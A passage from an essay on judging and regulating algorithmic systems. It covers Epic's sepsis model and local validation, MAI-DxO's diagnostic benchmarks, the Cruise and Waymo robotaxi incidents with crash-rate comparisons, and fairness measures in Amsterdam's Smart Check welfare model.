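
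Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because they depend partly on how closely a device is monitored. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suspect that investors push these companies to launch too early, but wider use and better monitoring could also explain the pattern.

Even so, clearance creates public records, a benefit that critics tend to overlook. Researchers could study these devices because the FDA publishes lists of cleared and recalled devices. By contrast, the public learned how badly Epic's first version could perform because a university hospital had researchers with the time and data to check.

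### Why performance changes between hospitals

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Let *s* be the share of sepsis cases that a model catches, *f* the share of other patients it wrongly flags, and *p* the share of all patients who develop sepsis. The share of flagged patients who really have sepsis is then

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients at every hospital. In a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, 10,000 patients include 700 cases. The model flags 420 of them, along with 930 of the other 9,300 patients, so 31% of its flags are correct. In a hospital where only 2% develop sepsis, the same number of patients includes 200 cases. The model flags 120 of them, along with 980 of the other 9,800 patients, so 11% of its flags are correct. Staff at the second hospital would check about nine flagged patients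 to find one with sepsis, compared with about three at the first, even though the software and its error rates are the same.

In practice, the false-alarm rate does not stay the same either. These are Wong, Currey and colleagues' results for Epic's second version, set to catch 60% of cases at each site:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who developed sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
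| Other patients wrongly flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth in Cleveland, so on prevalence alone a larger share of Michigan's alerts should have been correct. In fact a smaller share were, because Michigan's false-alarm rate was about four times as high. With MetroHealth's false-alarm rate, about 39% of Michigan's alerts would have been correct. So even a hospital that knows its own sepsis rate can't work out from published results how many of its alerts will be correct.

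Patient mix probably explains much of the difference. The Michigan and Oregon sites are referral centres that treat the most complex cases, and the model seems to be better at spotting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops on the ward. Patients at the referral centres also stay longer, which gives the model many more chances to raise a false alarm. The typical patient received 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. The first version similarly performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

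A threshold score of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory, but Michigan had to set the threshold at 14 to catch the same share. A national rule that certified a single threshold would have been wrong for some of these hospitals.

The software's usefulness also depends on the hospital's workflow. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores are unreliable. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without a blood count, so the researchers excluded them. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching 42% of all sepsis patients. Staff may have recognised some of the excluded patients on arrival, but a manager who expected the software to catch 60% of all sepsis would be mistaken. People on site know details that a regulator does not, such as how quickly the laboratory returns blood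 counts at night.

The number of alerts can become a problem even when the model hasn't changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, within about four weeks of admitting its first COVID-19 patient, after nurses reported getting too many alerts. COVID-19 had changed who was in the hospital, and staff had less time to respond. The nurses raised the problem more than a year before the first version's poor results at Michigan were published. Nobody knows whether the pause helped patients, since it also silenced the correct alerts. But this is a good example of staff using contextual judgement to notice a change that earlier testing could not have covered.

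With the second version, staff must still deal with between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduces the total, but most of the remaining alerts are still false.

### Local validation and who can afford it

A hospital can test a model silently by recording its scores without showing them to staff, then comparing them with which patients develop the condition. It must first choose a definition of the condition, because billing codes and clinical signs can give different answers. After the test, it can set an alert threshold by weighing missed cases against the number of alerts its nurses can handle. It should also check whether the model works equally well for different groups of patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond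 what the groups' differing sepsis rates would explain.

Few people object to this in principle. An Epic spokesperson told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that the company already gives customers guidance consistent with it. The American Hospital Association, in *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, urges hospital leaders to pay closer attention to validation. But this advice leaves the work to the buyer, and many buyers can't do it well.

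Staff and money are part of the problem, but small hospitals also lack patients. To estimate the share of cases a model catches to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence and a true figure of about 60%, a hospital needs

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 369 sepsis cases.

MetroHealth sees that many in about 11 weeks. A small hospital with 3,000 patients a year and a sepsis rate of 2% would need six years, by which time the model and the patients would have changed. If it accepted a margin of 10 points, it would still need about 18 months. As with the rule of three, the number of cases sets the limit, and local knowledge can't remove it.

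In a 2023 survey of American hospitals, which Paige Nong and colleagues analysed in Health Affairs, 61% of those using predictive models had tested their accuracy on local data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and those belonging to larger systems were more likely to have run these tests, so a patient's protection depends partly on the hospital's finances.

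This is the best argument against leaving the decision to each hospital, since local judgement is a safeguard only where somebody exercises it. The continued use of Epic's first version supports the argument. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and nearly three years after Epic released a better version, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original. Some may have tested it and found that it worked well enough for their patients, but it is hard to believe that all of them had.

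In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance. They advise hospitals to set up formal oversight of AI tools, assess risk and bias, monitor performance after launch and report safety incidents confidentially. Making these steps compulsory might reach the hospitals that currently do nothing, but inspectors would have to look at the test results. Otherwise, hospitals could produce policies and committee minutes without testing anything, much as surgical teams ticked boxes for conversations that never took place.

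Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA instead require prospective testing or grant clearances that expire unless the maker supplies further evidence. One advantage is that the company that profits from the device would bear the cost. A regulator could also require results from several kinds of hospital, including small ones, so that a rural hospital could look up how the model performed somewhere similar. The hospital would still need to check its own blood-count times and staffing, but that costs far less than a full validation study.

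### Strong results on simulated cases

The sepsis model is a narrow tool with modest accuracy. Newer systems diagnose a wide range of diseases, and some do much better than doctors in tests. In October 2026, Science published a study of Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which the company announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

Medical AI usually receives all of a patient's information at once. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO instead coordinates a simulated panel of medical experts to choose questions for the patient, identify which examination findings matter, select tests, and update the possible diagnoses as results arrive.

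The researchers tested MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and on a second group of cases closer to an emergency department's everyday work. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases. Doctors correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On the second group, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%. A version designed to limit spending on tests scored 81% on the difficult cases.

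These large differences show that the system, when given the facts of a case and allowed to ask for more, diagnoses far more accurately than a general doctor working alone. A hospital should not dismiss this result just because the cases were simulated. Delay may also harm patients whom doctors misdiagnose in the meantime.

A hospital deciding whether to use MAI-DxO would still lack some information it needs. The comparison left out the specialists and teams who normally handle such difficult cases in hospitals. Each of the journal's cases also has a disease to find, so they can't show how often the system would pursue a serious illness in someone with a minor complaint. The sepsis results show how much this false-alarm rate can vary. The simulation can't show whether patients will answer clearly, whether the scanner will be free, or whether doctors will notice when the system is wrong.

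Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes how researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model real cases from the hospital's emergency department. They graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission, and it matched or often outperformed doctors. This is useful local evidence for Beth Israel, but the hospital had already treated these patients, so the test could not show how staff would respond to the model's advice.

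Microsoft also plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors working independently. The company has not given a start date. The results should be much better evidence of how the system would perform in deployment at Beth Israel than the simulated cases are, but they may not apply to a small rural hospital, which has different patients and fewer specialists to call.

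Any test result also applies to a particular version of the system. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that much of MAI-DxO's improvement came from the underlying language models, and that the system performed best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Replacing the model may well improve the system, but the hospital would then be using a version that nobody had tested there.

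The FDA might not review such a system before hospitals use it. In its 2026 presentation, the agency says it may choose not to oversee software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, provided that a health professional reviews and finalises the result. Software that diagnoses from medical images would still need oversight, and so would software that advises patients directly, because the exemption covers only tools for professionals. Depending on how Microsoft designs and markets MAI-DxO, a hospital's own test could be the only one done before its doctors start using the system.

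## Driverless cars: permits, safety standards and unusual situations

A doctor can reject a diagnosis that software suggests, but a driverless taxi acts on its own decisions, with nobody at the wheel to overrule them. Contextual judgement still matters both in driving and in deciding which streets, hours and weather the cars are ready for. Human drivers use it from second to second, while a driverless car has to manage without it or ask a remote operator for help. The evidence on driving now favours the best driverless cars over human drivers, but it has much less bearing on who should decide where and when they run.

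### How a driverless car gets permission

Under *self-certification*, car manufacturers in the United States declare that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the government does not approve designs before sale. Once cars are on sale, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests them, investigates defects and presses for recalls. The standards deal with equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and do not include a driving test for software. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its software because cars had passed stopped school buses. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the space for any federal standard that the product fails to meet is blank.

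States control who may drive on their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Applicants for deployment must name the operating conditions their cars can handle and certify that the cars can't drive themselves in any others. They must also certify that they have concluded from their own tests that the cars are safe. The permit is therefore limited to the named operating conditions, but the company proposes those conditions and does most of the testing.

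European countries and many others use *type approval*, in which an authority examines a car's design before the car can go on sale. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covered one narrow function, keeping a car in its lane on motorways. The European Union adopted rules for fully driverless vehicles in 2022. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a much broader draft regulation. The draft would require manufacturers to have a safety case and a safety management system, and would also require tests and continued monitoring once the cars are on the road.

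Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, authorised vehicles must meet the goal of driving at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. This is a stricter benchmark than average human driving, which includes driving by people who are drunk or looking at a phone. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services before then.

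### What three safety standards ask for

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily someone could control the outcome. Hazards with higher grades require more rigorous design and testing. Grading how easily someone could control the outcome raises the same problem as Boeing's assumptions about pilot reactions, and a passenger in the back of a robotaxi can't control the outcome.

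ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A camera may work properly but be unable to see under the car, or a prediction program may run as written and still misjudge what a pedestrian will do. Engineers look for situations that expose such weaknesses, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

UL 4600 requires a safety case covering the whole operation, including remote staff, maintenance and the response to crashes. It lists many topics that the safety case must address, but sets no pass mark and prescribes few specific tests. It also requires an independent assessment, and measurements after launch to show whether the safety case still holds. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the work on the standard.

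| Standard | Source of danger | Question about a pedestrian under the car |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Something malfunctions | Could a faulty sensor or computer hide her? |
| ISO 21448 | The design works as intended but falls short | Can working sensors and software recognise her there? |
| UL 4600 | Anything in the vehicle or its operation | Why is it safe to move after a collision before a person has looked? |

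All three standards are voluntary in the United States. A company could meet ISO 26262 in full without asking the questions in the second and third rows.

### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had the permits it needed. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had let it operate without safety drivers, and in August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let it charge fares. San Francisco's emergency services had complained for months that robotaxis were blocking roads and obstructing crews at emergencies. A week after the CPUC's decision, a Cruise car failed to give way to a fire engine and collided with it, and the DMV made Cruise run fewer cars.

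Koopman reconstructed what happened next in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), using reports that Cruise commissioned from a law firm and outside engineers. At 9.29 pm on 2 October, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the signal. The Cruise software predicted that she would clear the car's lane in time, so the car accelerated from 5.5 to about 13.5 mph while she was still in that lane. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

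Oncoming traffic then blocked her way, and the Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and knocked her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise software had been tracking her and the Nissan on paths consistent with a collision, but it "did not consider the potential of a collision" between them. The Cruise car could have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. It responded about half a second later, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped.

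A twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off again. The software had wrongly recorded a side impact, and it was programmed to pull out of the traffic lane after one. The manoeuvre is meant to reach what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*, which means a stable stop but not necessarily the lowest possible risk. The car dragged the woman 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, until her body made a wheel slip, which triggered another stop. She survived with severe injuries.

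Pulling over makes sense after a scrape along the side of the car, because it clears the road. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the car to do this in response to complaints about blocked lanes. The outside engineers found no hardware or software failure. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them as a trapped person. The engineers accepted that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and investigated before driving on.

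Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman disagrees, since anyone can foresee that a car may knock a pedestrian into the next lane. Even if nobody had foreseen it, Cruise could have prevented the dragging with a crude rule: after hitting anything that might be a person, stay still until a human has looked. The car did contact the remote support centre, but it was already pulling over when staff there connected.

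The crash followed an unusual sequence of events on an ordinary city street. A permit can exclude driving in snow or on motorways, but it would be hard to write one that excludes a collision in the next lane.

### What Cruise told the regulators

By 3.45 the next morning, at least 100 Cruise employees could have known about the dragging, because colleagues had described it on the company's messaging system. Reporters saw a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise played, or tried to play, the full video for government officials but did not mention the dragging, and some officials may have missed it because of a poor internet connection. According to Koopman, San Francisco's emergency responders did notice and asked questions. They knew what crash scenes looked like, but the city had no power to regulate robotaxis.

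The DMV later obtained the full video, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains that the agency can suspend permits immediately when there is an unreasonable risk to public safety. The agency accused Cruise of running unsafe cars and misrepresenting safety information. Koopman thinks the suspension was arguably more a reaction to feeling misled than to the crash.

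It is disputed how deliberate the omission was. Cruise's law firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed over 200,000 documents, and Cruise stressed that the firm had not established that anyone intended to mislead regulators in the oral briefings. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included GM and that the firm's report left out GM's internal discussions. The written reports are harder to excuse. Two reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, and the agency fined Cruise $1.5 million (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, 2024). Prosecutors announced a further $500,000 payment to resolve a criminal charge (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

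Cruise's conduct fits Burnat and Davidson's model of proxy compliance, except that leaving out the evidence harmed the company far more than disclosure would have. The case is also a good argument for strict reporting rules, because nobody at the DMV could judge the manoeuvre until they knew it had happened.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses also came from a rule meant to keep traffic moving. Texas, like other states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights while children get on or off. Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct certain vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo, this caused no trouble until an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. A car would stop for a bus, classify itself as obstructing the bus, and drive on past the children's side of the road or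 the extended stop arm.

Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 related citations, but nobody had been hit. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so the cars received roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. Since there were no collisions, this defect would not have changed Waymo's crash rate.

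Austin's school district counted 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing. It asked Waymo to stop driving during student pickup and drop-off times. NHTSA's head of defect investigations, Tanya Topka, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. A later incident shows that its cars were still on the road at those hours.

At 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop, correctly, for a school bus loading students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, reports that the car then asked remote staff whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

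Adding a human made this decision worse. The agent was more than a thousand miles away and lacked the local knowledge that makes contextual judgement valuable, but the drivers who were there did no better. The case is evidence against the view that human oversight is a safeguard in itself.

NHTSA began re-examining the recall on 9 November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency is examining 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Later changes may have worked where the first fix did not, but the lack of citations could also mean that violations went undetected.

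### When the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm what they have detected. So many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed, and some cars stopped in junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended the service that evening. It said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so most of the cars handled the outage.

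Remote staff can handle occasional requests for help if the cars send them at different times. A power cut makes every car need help for the same reason at once, much as a shared mistake undermined several layers of protection on the Nimrod. Testing one car at one dark junction would not have exposed the problem. Someone had to ask how many requests the staff could answer during a citywide event.

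Other failures have led Waymo to narrow the conditions in which its cars drive. NHTSA (2026) describes a recall issued because cars might slow down and then enter standing water on faster roads. Until it had a permanent fix, Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps. According to NHTSA, the company also restricted freeway driving after a similar recall over closed construction zones on freeways. Both responses are sensible, but they also mean the original operating conditions were too broad.

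NHTSA is also investigating a crash on 23 January 2026 in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. A crash like this doesn't by itself show bad driving, because children sometimes run into the road too late for any driver to stop.

### How the cars compare with human drivers

The best evidence for driverless cars is their crash record, which is strong. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by insurers and independent of Waymo. The largest study by crash type in a peer-reviewed journal, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), is by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of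 Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims, and Quartz (2026) reports more recent figures from Waymo.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021–2024 | 68% in crashes serious enough to report to police; 81% in injury crashes |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | 96% in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions (95% interval 87–99%) |
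| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% in property-damage claims; 92% in injury claims |
| Waymo's later figures | Over 220 million, to March 2026 | 94% in crashes with serious or fatal injuries |

In September 2026 Waymo raised its claimed reduction in serious crashes to 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Driverless cars also have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) looked at several companies' cars and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. For human drivers the two are equally common.

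Crash counts for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare fairly because companies had to report tiny bumps that human drivers would never mention to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 372 incidents involving driverless Waymos and kept the 64 they judged a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 of the other 308.

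That is hard to believe. Across all companies, police were involved in 16% of the incidents the researchers rejected. If we add back the same share of Waymo's rejected incidents, its rate is still about 44% below the human rate.

The injury figures need a larger correction, because nearly half of the Waymos in the reportable crashes were empty and had no passengers to injure. Jang found that someone was hurt in 66% of the human-driven crashes in the comparison and 28% of the driverless ones, but in 44% of the driverless ones when the car had someone in it. Empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in severity, but not the 68% reduction in crashes of all kinds.

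Deaths are too rare for 50 million miles to settle much. Human drivers in the study were in 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so at their rate Waymo would have had

50 × 0.022 = 1.1 fatal crashes.

Waymo had no fatal crashes, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of the same result. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatal crash rate was lower than that of human drivers.

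Results also vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways, where Waymo was not yet driving without a human, and warn that the results may not apply to new locations or other companies. No comparable rate exists for Cruise, which didn't publish the mileage needed to calculate one.

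Within these limits, a tested system crashes less than a person at the wheel who can see the road. Meehl found the same pattern when he compared formulas with experts. A human driver would probably have avoided dragging the woman in San Francisco, but human drivers cause many more ordinary crashes.

### Koopman's objection and the replies

Koopman thinks neither a good average safety record nor compliance with standards is enough to call a driverless car safe. He and the law professor William Widen argue that companies must meet industry standards, avoid negligent driving, fix recurring dangerous behaviour, and not shift risk onto vulnerable people. A car that saved many passengers but hit more cyclists could still have an excellent average record. A court hearing a negligence claim considers how the driver behaved on that occasion, so a million miles of good driving is no defence to running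 a red light.

Cruise's response to the crash shows how a company can misuse an average. Koopman reports that Cruise's leaders justified keeping the cars on the road by citing their overall safety record and calling the crash extremely rare. But the software had not changed, and the leaders could not tell from either point whether the cars would do the same thing after the next collision.

One reply is that critics hold machines to a standard that nobody applies to people. Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that we expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record. Smart Cities Dive reports that he wants people to judge the technology on millions of miles of data rather than one viral video. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation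 made the related argument that waiting for nearly perfect cars could lead to many avoidable deaths if cars only somewhat better than human drivers were already available.

Based on Teoh and colleagues' figures, shifting a million miles of driving from Waymo back to human drivers would add about 2.8 reportable crashes. A regulator who suspends a whole fleet after one bad incident should take that increase seriously.

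The fear that driverless cars endanger vulnerable road users also looks less justified for Waymo than it did. Teoh and colleagues had data on only three crashes with cyclists, too few to support any conclusion, but Kusano and colleagues found significantly fewer injury crashes involving cyclists and pedestrians. Another advantage of software is that Waymo could update more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, faster than anyone could retrain human drivers. But fast updates can also spread defects, as when the August release gave the whole fleet the school-bus defect.

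Koopman's point holds despite these replies, because a good average does not justify tolerating a known and fixable danger. Even the IIHS researchers, whose results favour Waymo, write that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a deployment "safe". But Koopman's argument supports correcting particular behaviour or restricting where the cars drive much more strongly than it supports removing a fleet with Waymo's record.

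### Deciding where and when the cars drive

A company is not qualified to decide alone where its cars should go just because they drive better. Before the Cruise crash, San Francisco had asked the CPUC to set safety requirements and let robotaxis expand only in stages, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC* (2023). The city's firefighters knew how often the cars got in their way. The CPUC approved the expansion anyway, and Cruise planned to launch in other cities even after the DMV limited its fleet.

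City officials are not neutral, and they may give too much weight to the inconveniences they see and too little to crashes that never happen. They also can't estimate a crash rate by watching the street. But the Austin schools made a narrow request based on facts anyone could check: when the buses ran, where they stopped and how many times a Waymo had passed one. A pause of a few hours on school days would have reduced safety only slightly, and the two crashes in the IIHS data could not show that the cars were safer than human drivers in Austin.

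A regulator could require companies to answer such requests in writing, with evidence, before extending their operating conditions. It could also require a safety driver whenever a company enters a new kind of road. Waymo would meet these demands more easily than a company with no public record.

Local officials would need better data to use that power well. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that American companies do not have to publish how far their cars drive. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report mileage by month, place and type of supervision. A city could then see whether its results were more like those in Phoenix or San Francisco.

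## Bias testing: Amsterdam's welfare model and New York's hiring law

Testing whether an algorithm treats groups fairly requires choosing a measure, and the same model can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. There is no agreed definition of a better result, as there is for driverless cars, where researchers argue about which crashes to count but agree that fewer crashes are better. Amsterdam chose its own measure for a model that screened welfare applications. New York City wrote a measure into a law on hiring software and required employers to publish the results.

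### Amsterdam's Smart Check

An algorithm had played a leading role in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and the government resigned. Rotterdam had ranked welfare recipients with a model that used their clothing and their fluency in Dutch. Amsterdam wanted its own welfare model to do better. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that followed the project closely, writes in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that the city spent five years and hundreds of thousands of euros on it, hired consultants and took advice from academics.

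The model, Smart Check, was meant to replace caseworkers' manual first screening of applications. Caseworkers pass doubtful applications to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting and visit their home. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and to reject a larger share of those it did investigate.

Lighthouse Reports' technical report, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, describes the model as an explainable boosting machine, which adds up contributions from its inputs so that staff can see what raised a score. It had 15 inputs and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, shows that the inputs covered the applicant's address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The model did not use gender, nationality or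 ethnic background, though the developers knew that other inputs could act as proxies for them.

When the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third decided whether to approve it. The city trained staff not to rely too heavily on the model and completed several formal assessments, including one on data protection and one on human rights.

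The training data were a weaker point. Amsterdam trained the model on past investigations, so it could learn the caseworkers' mistakes as well as their skill. The city admitted the label "worth investigating" was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried that label, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of people in their ordinary work.

The city also asked a council of welfare recipients, members of the group the model would score, for feedback on the system's design. The council sharply criticised the project, but the city still ran a live pilot.

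### One model, four measures

Lighthouse Reports obtained the model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants before the city tried to correct any bias:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

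Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 346, 137 of them wrongly. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it flagged 530, 177 of them wrongly. An innocent non-Dutch applicant was much more likely to face an investigation than an innocent Dutch one. But a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. Either group could use these figures to argue that the model discriminated against them.

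Better programming cannot remove this conflict entirely. Let *p* be the share of a group that is worth investigating, *t* the share of those people whom the model flags, and *d* the share of its flags that are wrong. Correct flags make up *pt* of the group, and there are *d*/(1 − *d*) wrong flags for each correct one. The chance that the model flags an innocent person is then

*p*/(1 − *p*) × *d*/(1 − *d*) × *t*.

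The published percentages imply that *p* was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, so the first factor is 0.89 for Dutch applicants and 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants. Even if the flags were equally reliable for both groups and the model caught the same share of cases in each, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would be 1.67 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent Dutch applicant. A city can make all three rates equal only if *p* is the same in both groups or the model makes no false accusations.

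Lighthouse Reports goes further and says that reducing bias by one measure always increases it by another. The formula doesn't support that, because a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, even though the measures cannot all be equal.

There is also some reason to doubt the values of *p*. They are far above 7%, so the table probably describes test data rather than live use. They also depend on caseworkers' opinions of what was worth investigating. If caseworkers were quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants, their bias affects the 60% and, through it, every measure in the table except the first.

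Amsterdam decided to equalise the second measure, the number of wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group. The city reasoned that needless investigations cause the harm, so each group should face them at the same rate. No general standard could have supplied this contextual judgement, because it depends on what a welfare investigation is like for the person under suspicion. However, the choice also made the problem look smaller. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged. The figure an honest applicant would care about is the 70% higher likelihood among people who had done nothing to deserve investigation.

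### The correction and the live pilot

The city first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Caseworkers re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

The caseworkers were also biased, but against different groups. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and seemed to wrongly investigate Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Overall, the first model was harder on vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

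Amsterdam then *reweighted* the training data. Among past cases worth investigating, developers gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases not worth investigating, they did the opposite. This weakened the link in the data between having a non-Western nationality and being worth investigating. When the city retested the model, it wrongly flagged almost the same share of people in both groups.

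The correction, which covered only nationality, substantially widened the gap in how often flags were wrong. It also increased the disadvantage of full-time parents, who had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged. The city nevertheless stated in its Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judged applications better than a member of staff.

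In the summer of 2023, the city used the model to screen every incoming application. The bias reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more likely than men. Investigations mostly increased, and they were hardly more likely to find a real problem than those caseworkers had chosen.

The model's false positives explain the rise in investigations. Suppose that 7% of applicants merit investigation and that the table's error rates for Dutch applicants apply to everyone, which implies that the model catches about 44% of the cases it should. Out of 1,000 applicants, it would correctly flag 31 of the 70 who merit investigation and wrongly flag about 240 of the other 930, for a total of about 271. Caseworkers would have flagged about 70 people in all. Lighthouse Reports points out that a higher threshold would have reduced the number of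 people the model flagged.

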